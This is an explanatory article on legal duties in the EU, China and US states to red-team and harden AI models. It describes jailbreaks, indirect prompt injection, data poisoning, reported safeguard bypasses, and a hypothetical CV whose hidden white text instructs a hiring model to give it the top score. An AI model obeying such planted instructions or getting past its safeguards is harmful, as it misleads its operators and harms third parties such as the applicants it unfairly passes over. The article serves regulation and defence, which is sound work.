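# Legal duties on AI developers to test and harden models against attack

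## Why AI safeguards can be bypassed, and what kinds of duty follow

The European Union, China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois now require companies that build artificial intelligence models to test them against deliberate attack, to strengthen them, or at least to publish how they do so. The rules mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which respond to written requests with text, computer code and, increasingly, actions. A model that helps a chemistry student or a programmer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers add safeguards, in the model or around it, meant to prevent harmful output or actions. People keep getting past these safeguards, and no developer has shown a defence that stops every attack. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what duties to impose on companies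 that cannot promise success.

### How a model gets its safeguards

Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts well what comes next. At that point, it will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as a recipe for bread. They then train it on examples of requests and good responses, including many dangerous requests to which the good response is a refusal. This training makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it does not give the model a list of banned topics to look up, and its effect on requests unlike the training examples is hard to predict. Safeguards can be bypassed largely because people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways and the developer can train on only some of them.

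Most leading developers add filters. The most common is a classifier, a smaller AI model that reads the request, the answer or both and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many harmless requests. A later version did about as well on synthetic tests while raising refusals by only 0.38%. Developers also search past conversations for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, and limit who can use the most capable versions.

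Every filter needs a threshold, and wherever the developer sets it, the filter will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The problem is worst in cybersecurity, because a consultant hired to test a bank's network and a thief who wants to rob the bank may type the same request, and a filter usually cannot check who is asking or with what authority. A developer could block the whole subject, but then everyone who defends networks for a living would lose the model's help with that work. So a legal duty to harden a model also indirectly requires the developer to make it somewhat less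 useful.

### Four ways to attack

An adversarial input is designed to make an AI system err or behave in a way its developer wanted to prevent. The best-known type is the jailbreak, which gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk are usually third parties. Testers treat universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, as more serious than those that unlock a single answer.

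Adversarial examples come from an older line of research, much of it on systems that classify images or other data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes them as ordinary data samples that an adversary has modified to change a system's output, often too subtly for a human overseer to notice. For example, altering a few pixels can change the label that an image classifier gives to a photograph.

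In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in data that a model will read, and the user is the victim. For example, if a company uses an AI assistant to sort its email, an outsider can send a message containing a command to the assistant, which the assistant may carry out. This can happen because a language model takes in its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The weakness matters more as people connect models to mailboxes, files and payment accounts.

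Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker plants corrupted material in the developer's training data, which leaves a flaw in the finished model. Sometimes the flaw lies dormant until a particular trigger appears, and testers who do not know the trigger may never find it. These differences between attacks matter when drafting legal duties, because a rule about refusing dangerous requests does not protect the company with the email assistant, and testing finished models does little about poisoned training data.

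### Red-teaming and its limits

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. Developers use their own staff, hire specialist firms, pay members of the public for each flaw they report, and give government institutes early access. The testers need access to the model, a list of things it should refuse, and skilled time or computing power. They give the developer a record of the attacks that worked, ideally with a measure of how hard each was to find. The developer uses this record to retrain the model or adjust the filters.

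Before Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing it and a sister model without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account as reported by Quartz (2026). SC Media reported that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, which yielded two jailbreaks for particular, simpler tasks and no universal one. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored Fable 5 to general use on 1 July with a new filter that, by Anthropic's measurement,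 blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check. If Anthropic was right, the red-teamers were not wrong either, because they had looked for a universal jailbreak and this bypass was narrower. A clean test result depends heavily on what the testers agreed to count as a jailbreak, and the term was also disputed in the week of the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

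Testing also has a statistical limit. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate of such attempts is below roughly 3/*n*. For 100,000 attempts, that is 3 in 100,000. Real attempts are not independent, since testers borrow from one another, so the true bound is looser. The bound also covers only the kinds of attempts the testers made, while attackers look for approaches nobody tried and can reuse and share any that work. No number of failed attempts can rule out such an approach, because nobody can list all the inputs a language model might receive.

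### How far safeguards have hardened

Some AI safeguards have become much harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly forty times the effort. The expert still succeeded, and by the time of the report the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

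The fortyfold gain comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is not a general rate of improvement. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) put the effort needed to bypass safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

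The best-defended models did better in more recent tests. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. It then calculated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that such a search would cost more than $14,000, which is not a large sum for a criminal group. FAR.AI warned against treating these results as proof that a model is safe. Its headline figures are for a low-effort attacker, and for some models, applying real expertise produced about ten times as many universal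 jailbreaks.

It is unsettled whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models of 2026, but single failures still occur. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, measures the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice they are not independent, and a developer that watches for repeated tries can close the account long before the fiftieth, which is a good argument for monitoring.

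Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. This belief benefits developers by lowering what people can expect of them, but government testers' results also support it. Differences in how well developers' models resist attack are probably more important for the law. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully predicts resistance). It attributed the differences mostly to effort and resources. FAR.AI likewise found that every weakness it exposed was to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. Developers therefore have some control over whether their models can be broken in ten minutes, even though they cannot make them unbreakable.

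### Three kinds of duty

A legislature that wants to influence that choice can require a result, a process or disclosure, and real statutes often mix them.

A duty to reach a result requires a developer to achieve a set outcome by any method it chooses. For example, a hypothetical law might require a chatbot to refuse at least 95 of the 100 questions on an official list before release. The developer could retrain the model, add filters or do something else, but lawmakers, not the developer, decide whether 95 is enough. That decision is hard. Requiring zero jailbreaks might keep every model off the market, so the rule has to allow some failures, and a high score on a known list may only show that the developer prepared for the list.

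The rule also needs a way to distinguish trivial failures from dangerous ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily they can be turned into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A pass mark in a statute does not adjust in this way. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, 2026).

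A duty to follow a process specifies what a developer must do. For example, a rule might require a developer to have outsiders attack the model for 200 hours before release and to record what it did about each failure they found. A developer can comply and still release a model that breaks. It decides whom to hire, which attacks to try, which failures to repair and when the model is good enough, unless the rule adds a standard such as "reasonable" or "state of the art" (the generally acknowledged best current practice). The EU AI Act sets such a standard for high-risk systems, meaning those for uses the Act lists as risky, such as hiring. Nolte and colleagues explain that these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, which allows for some remaining risk. Someone then has to decide what is appropriate, possibly a standards body or a judge, years after the release.

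A duty to disclose interferes least with the safeguards. A law might require a developer to publish, every year, how it tests its models against attack and what the tests found. The developer still decides how much to test. It may lawfully report that it does very little and face the reaction of customers, journalists and investors. Lawmakers can strengthen the duty by requiring developers to follow the practices they publish, but a company that promises a lot then takes on a heavier legal burden than one that promises almost nothing.

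A developer could comply with all three invented rules and still face a working bypass within a week. If the rules had applied to Fable 5 in June 2026, the Amazon bypass would not have changed the model's score on an official list of questions. The thousands of hours of outside testing would have far exceeded the 200-hour requirement, and compliance with the disclosure rule would have depended on whether Anthropic had described its tests accurately.

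### When harm follows

A developer that breaches such a duty typically answers to a regulator, which can fine it or order changes. Whether people who suffer harm can recover money from the developer is a separate question of liability. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was, although in product cases the injured person usually still has to prove that the product was defective. A compliance defence protects a defendant from liability, wholly or in part, if it met a legal duty. A safe harbour is a compliance defence written into a statute, with stated conditions.

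Suppose a developer complies with the statute by running 200 hours of tests and repairing what the testers find, then releases the model. A month later, a stranger uses a new jailbreak to obtain working attack code and shuts down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues in negligence, it will point to a filter that a competitor was already using and that would have stopped the request, and the developer will point to its testing. Under strict liability, the testing would count for little, and the parties would argue over whether a model that strangers can jailbreak is defective when its rivals may have the same weakness. If a safe harbour applies, the hospital may lose before the court considers the filter. Can a developer still be at fault if it followed the statute and the harm came through a gap that lawmakers knew would remain?

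## The EU AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems

Article 15 is the EU AI Act's most detailed rule on withstanding attack, and it covers only high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends for it, not on how capable its model is. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A simple program that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that can write attack code usually is not. Separate duties, including adversarial testing, apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

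The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems used in the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The second is AI that is a safety component of a medical device, a lift or a similar product, or is itself such a product, if product safety law requires a third-party assessment of that product. A provider can exempt an Annex III system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants will almost always be high-risk.

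An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Many chatbot companies may be able to avoid these obligations with a line in their terms of use.

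### The new dates

These duties do not yet apply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days before the first date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

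If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a design before the relevant date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. The exemption could last for decades for AI systems used in lifts. It will probably end quickly for software built on language models, because a provider still using its 2027 model in 2030 would have few customers, and replacing the model would almost certainly be a significant change.

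The 2026 regulation may also narrow what Article 15 covers. It moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that it can limit the Act's requirements for those products.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

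Paragraph 1 of Article 15, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle, but sets no numerical minimum. Paragraph 2 asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and does not mention cybersecurity by name.

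Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any known circumstances that could lower it. A buyer should therefore learn what kinds of attack the provider tried.

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or from its interaction with people and other systems. Providers may use backup components and fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also keep biased outputs from feeding back into its training.

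Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "model flaws" and four kinds of attack specific to AI: poisoning of training data, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which extract training data or the model itself.

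The Act's list of attacks does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the list's vocabulary comes from research on systems that classify images and data. But the phrase about inputs designed to make a model err is broad enough to cover a hidden instruction.

Nolte and colleagues connect these paragraphs to machine-learning terminology. Researchers use "robustness" for coping with both natural changes in data, such as images from a new X-ray machine, and deliberate manipulation. The Act uses "robustness" for the first and includes the second under "cybersecurity". This split by cause fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. The mismatch matters in practice because a certificate under the older law can count as proof of cybersecurity under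 Article 15.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. Nolte and colleagues read "resilient" in paragraph 5 as slightly less demanding than "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4, and suggest this is because faults are mostly within the provider's control and attackers are not. The next sentence of paragraph 5 requires only solutions appropriate to the risks, which probably defeats the opposite argument that "resilient" is stricter because it makes no allowance for what is impossible. If Nolte and colleagues are right, a provider owes applicants a little more protection against a badly scanned CV than against a dishonest one.

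Another difficulty is that researchers mostly test models, whereas Article 15 applies to systems, which also include filters, databases, interfaces and sensors. Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring the provider to assess each component and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. This helps a provider that protects an easily fooled model with a good filter. It also means that a model's good test scores do not show that a product built on it complies.

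The Act does not define several terms in Article 15, including "robustness", "lifecycle" and "consistently". To decide whether a vulnerability is "AI-specific", Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether it would disappear if the model were replaced with a program that follows fixed rules. Prompt injection clearly meets this test, because a fixed-rule program such as a keyword counter does not obey instructions in the documents it reads. They also point out that paragraph 4 requires organisational as well as technical measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. It is therefore unclear whether Article 15 requires a provider to have, for example, staff who handle reports of new attacks.

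### Too vague, and built for a different kind of system

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. They argue that nobody can assess robustness until they have settled what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which disturbances ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on how the system is used. For example, resistance to deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

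This is a fair description of the article, but a law that covers both border control and exam marking could hardly set one threshold for both. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and Tamponi and colleagues' stronger criticism is that the planned standards are also too general. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the European standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, which gives little more than an overview of methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular sectors, with a shared and regularly updated collection of tests.

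Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. For Article 15, they list stress tests, data drift detection, deliberate fault injection, backup components, handover to a human when the system fails, and a check that the system's confidence matches its performance. Under robustness to attack, the only check is whether anyone has red-teamed the system. An assessor who followed this list would learn whether testing took place, but would need another basis for judging whether the results were good enough.

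Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures for AI agents, which pursue a goal through long sequences of actions with little supervision. Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but employees talked it into steep discounts and it lost money. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. It would be hard to state the "accuracy" of such a system in its instructions for use, because it handled many tasks adequately but made a few absurd decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest of the three measures to capturing the problem. They add that many agents will not count as high-risk, so Article 15 will not apply to them.

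### How much resistance is enough

Articles 8 and 9 determine the required level of robustness and cybersecurity. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires them to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and address them in a fixed order of preference. Providers must first remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the deployers (the organisations that use the system).

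Article 9 permits some residual risk if the risk from each hazard and the overall risk are both acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complete protection against attack. The Act does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and a regulator may disagree later.

State of the art and acceptable risk are different tests, and a provider could pass one and fail the other. Suppose the best available defences still let through one attack in five. A provider that used all of them would meet the state of the art, but if its system decided who received emergency care, a regulator could reasonably find the remaining risk unacceptable and conclude that nobody should sell such a system yet. A provider with a small residual risk might still fail the state-of-the-art test for leaving out an inexpensive filter that all its competitors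 use. Current models differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so the comparison with competitors could be uncomfortable for some developers.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by supplying adequate technical information. Few known attacks would fall entirely outside the article, even among those that nobody knows how to stop, because a provider can nearly always warn its customers about a weakness and can often limit what the system is able to do.

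Article 9(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers choose the metrics and thresholds, but must do so before seeing the results. Nolte and colleagues warn that a system can look more robust under one metric than under another, which gives providers a reason to pick the most favorable one. Article 9 also allows providers to balance the requirements against one another. They can therefore weigh the benefits of a stricter filter against the legitimate inputs it would block, though researchers disagree about whether greater robustness must reduce accuracy.

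### Is a user who jailbreaks a system an "unauthorised third party"?

Paragraph 5 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties". Many jailbreaks come from people with valid accounts, and the paragraph may not cover these if the phrase excludes account holders. No court has decided whether it does, because the paragraph does not yet apply.

On a narrow reading, "unauthorised third parties" does not include users who jailbreak a system. A person given access by the deployer is authorised, and arguably not a third party either. The Act also has a separate concept for people using a system wrongly, the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of Article 9. The 2026 regulation gives this reading some support. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has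 no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The explanatory recital treats users' circumvention of those safeguards as a form of foreseeable misuse and does not describe those users as third parties attacking the system.

On a broad reading, a person is unauthorised if they had no permission for the particular act, even if they were allowed to use the system. Someone with permission to ask a chatbot questions, for example, has no permission to switch off its restrictions. Nolte and colleagues do not settle the meaning of the phrase, but they place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, because a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability to get past a safety constraint. The broad reading also fits the list of attacks in paragraph 5, which describes inputs by their purpose rather than by who sends them. And it would be strange for a security rule to leave out the people best placed to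 attack, such as the employees who were allowed to speak to Claude and talked it into discounts.

The broad reading seems the better one where members of the public use a deployer's system, as a bank's customers might. It is weaker for the deployer's own staff, who act on its behalf and whom it can discipline. The choice of reading matters less than one might expect, because a provider can no longer plausibly call jailbreaking unforeseeable and must deal with it under Article 9 either way. The choice does affect how the provider must deal with it, since paragraph 5 calls for technical solutions, while a provider that treats jailbreaks purely as misuse has more room to rely on instructions and training for the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention, and this gap is an example.

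### Proving compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, and add the CE mark. Under Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers in every Annex III area except biometrics assess themselves. They examine their own quality management, documentation and design process, and no outsider has to review the system. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own legislation, and a manufacturer can use a route without an outside assessor only if it has applied harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

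A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that meets such a standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" would be very useful for a rule as open as Article 15, because a provider could point to a published test procedure instead of defending its own idea of "appropriate".

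Article 15 still had no harmonised standard when the first standard under the Act appeared. The Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on robustness, cybersecurity and other subjects by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management and is part of a wider suite. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. Because EN 18286 governs how a provider organises its work, even full compliance with it creates no presumption that the provider's system resists attack.

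The process for developing the remaining standards is contentious. Companies with products to sell help draft them, and Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright keeps finished standards from being freely available. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the openness of the process with the Commission on 27 November 2026. The Commission must also publish its own guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

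A presumption of conformity would extend only to what the standard covers, so one based on a 2027 standard would not apply to a type of attack that first appears in 2029. Article 82 also lets an authority order a provider to change or withdraw a system that complies fully with the Act but still presents a risk.

Providers can also show that a system is secure through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Under the AI Act's new Article 42(3), which the 2026 regulation added to make an existing link more visible, a high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This doesn't extend to accuracy or to robustness against accidents, and it applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience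 Act covers the Article 15 requirements. Manufacturers still have to deal with poisoned data and hostile inputs. Software offered purely as an online service will often fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The standards supporting that law are also late, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

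A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, and the 2026 regulation extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. A hiring-software company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a fine of at most €3 million. When setting a fine, authorities consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken, so careful testing can reduce the fine even if the company still breached its duties. National authorities enforce the rules in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office does so, with some exceptions, when the same company or group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Fines go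 to public funds, and product liability law determines whether an injured person can rely on the breach in a claim for damages.

### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose a software company sells a hiring system built on a language model that it licenses from a larger developer. The system scores each CV against the job advertisement and passes the best twenty to a recruiter. One applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, instructing the model to give this CV the highest possible score. The model processes the line, which human readers can't see, and puts the applicant at the top of the list. The person who would have been twentieth loses the chance of an interview without ever learning why.

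This is indirect prompt injection, and paragraph 5 applies. The applicant is a third party on either reading of the phrase, since he does not operate the system and has permission only to submit a CV. The white line is an input designed to make the model make a mistake. If the system had misjudged an honest CV because it misread its two-column layout, paragraph 4 would apply instead. The accuracy figure that paragraph 3 requires would not help the employer much here if the provider had measured it only on honest applications.

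The provider has to treat hidden instructions in CVs as a foreseeable risk, since people have been hiding text in CVs for years. Before testing, it needs a metric and a threshold. For example, it might require 95% confidence that hidden instructions lift no more than 1% of manipulated CVs into the top twenty. Suppose it inserts many kinds of instructions into 2,000 CVs that would not normally make the top twenty, and 12 get through. That is 0.6%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.97%, so the system narrowly passes. With 15 successes it would have failed, because the observed rate would have been 0.75% but the upper bound would have been about 1.15%.

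These numbers are invented, and the Act does not prescribe 1% or any other figure, but the provider must be able to defend the one it chooses. If an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and 3% of them contain hidden instructions, a success rate of 0.6% means that about two applicants a year gain an unfair advantage. The provider could argue that tired recruiters make far more mistakes than that. But applicants talk to one another, and once a phrase that works appears on social media, all 300 may use it. A success rate averaged over many kinds of attack will then no longer predict how many succeed.

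Paragraph 5 therefore calls for providers to detect, respond to and limit attacks as well as prevent them. To prevent the attack, the provider can convert each CV into an image and read back only the text that a person could see. To detect attacks that get past this step, it can run a classifier that looks for commands addressed to a machine, and it can respond by sending suspicious CVs to a recruiter unscored. It can limit the damage by allowing the model only to return a score. These measures have drawbacks. For example, a filter that looks for talk of prompt injection will flag the honest CV of a security researcher, who can then complain of unequal treatment. Article 9 leaves the provider to balance security against such harms and explain its choice.

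The provider also depends on the company that supplies the language model. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them, under which the supplier gives the provider the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply, based on the state of the art. The 2026 regulation made a breach of this duty punishable by the same fines. A supplier therefore risks a fine if it knows that text in documents can easily manipulate its model and doesn't tell the provider.

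The technical file should contain the risk assessment, the chosen metric and threshold with the reasons for them, the dated test reports, the 12 successful attacks and what the provider did about them, and a description of the security measures. In the instructions for use, the provider should tell the employer what it tested and that a visible but cleverly worded sentence may still influence a score. It might also recommend that a recruiter read the shortlisted CVs before inviting anyone. Because the assessment is internal, a regulator may not see any of this until someone complains.

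A provider may lawfully leave prompt injection itself unsolved. If an applicant in 2028 finds a new wording that defeats every reasonable defence, that alone does not put the provider in breach. The provider would be in a much weaker position if the trick were white text, which a well-known and easy-to-apply measure removes, or if it had never tested the system with manipulated CVs. The provider must also keep monitoring the system after the sale. Once it learns of the new wording, it must include the attack in its risk assessment as a known risk and decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

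## The EU's adversarial testing duty for the most capable general-purpose models

The company that licensed its language model to the hiring-software firm may have its own duties, regardless of what its customers build. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, while Article 15 does not yet apply. According to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

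### Which models have systemic risk

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count, however much computing power went into it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

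The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has this status if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

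Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools.

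The training-compute threshold is crude and may soon cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or make the presumption easier to contest. Training compute also doesn't measure how well a model resists attack, so a model that is easy to break carries the same duties as one that is hard to break.

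### Four duties and no pass mark

Article 55(1) sets out the duties, and its text is available on the page *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Point (a) requires providers to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Point (c) requires them to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

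Article 55 does not set a minimum number of tests, a maximum rate of successful attacks or a list of attacks to try. A provider could test diligently, find that every safeguard fails, and arguably still have done the testing that point (a) requires. It could instead be liable under the duty to mitigate, because it would have written proof that it knew of the risk. But the Act also does not define how far a provider must reduce a systemic risk.

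The duties also cover only attacks that create a systemic risk, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A jailbreak that unlocks instructions for a nerve agent clearly matters under Article 55. The white text in the CV does not, because the harm is that one applicant loses an interview. A hidden instruction that could take over millions of AI assistants at once might qualify.

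### The Code of Practice begins with a framework

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in this detail. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Only its safety and security chapter concerns attacks; the other two cover transparency and copyright. The quotations below come from the English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The chapter's word for safeguards is "mitigations".

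A developer first writes a safety framework, which it must formally approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. For each main risk, the framework sets measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The developer describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

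Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees some protection in requiring them to do so in advance, because a company cannot then quietly relax its limit when a launch date approaches. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must record and explain each change to the AI Office.

The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

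- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

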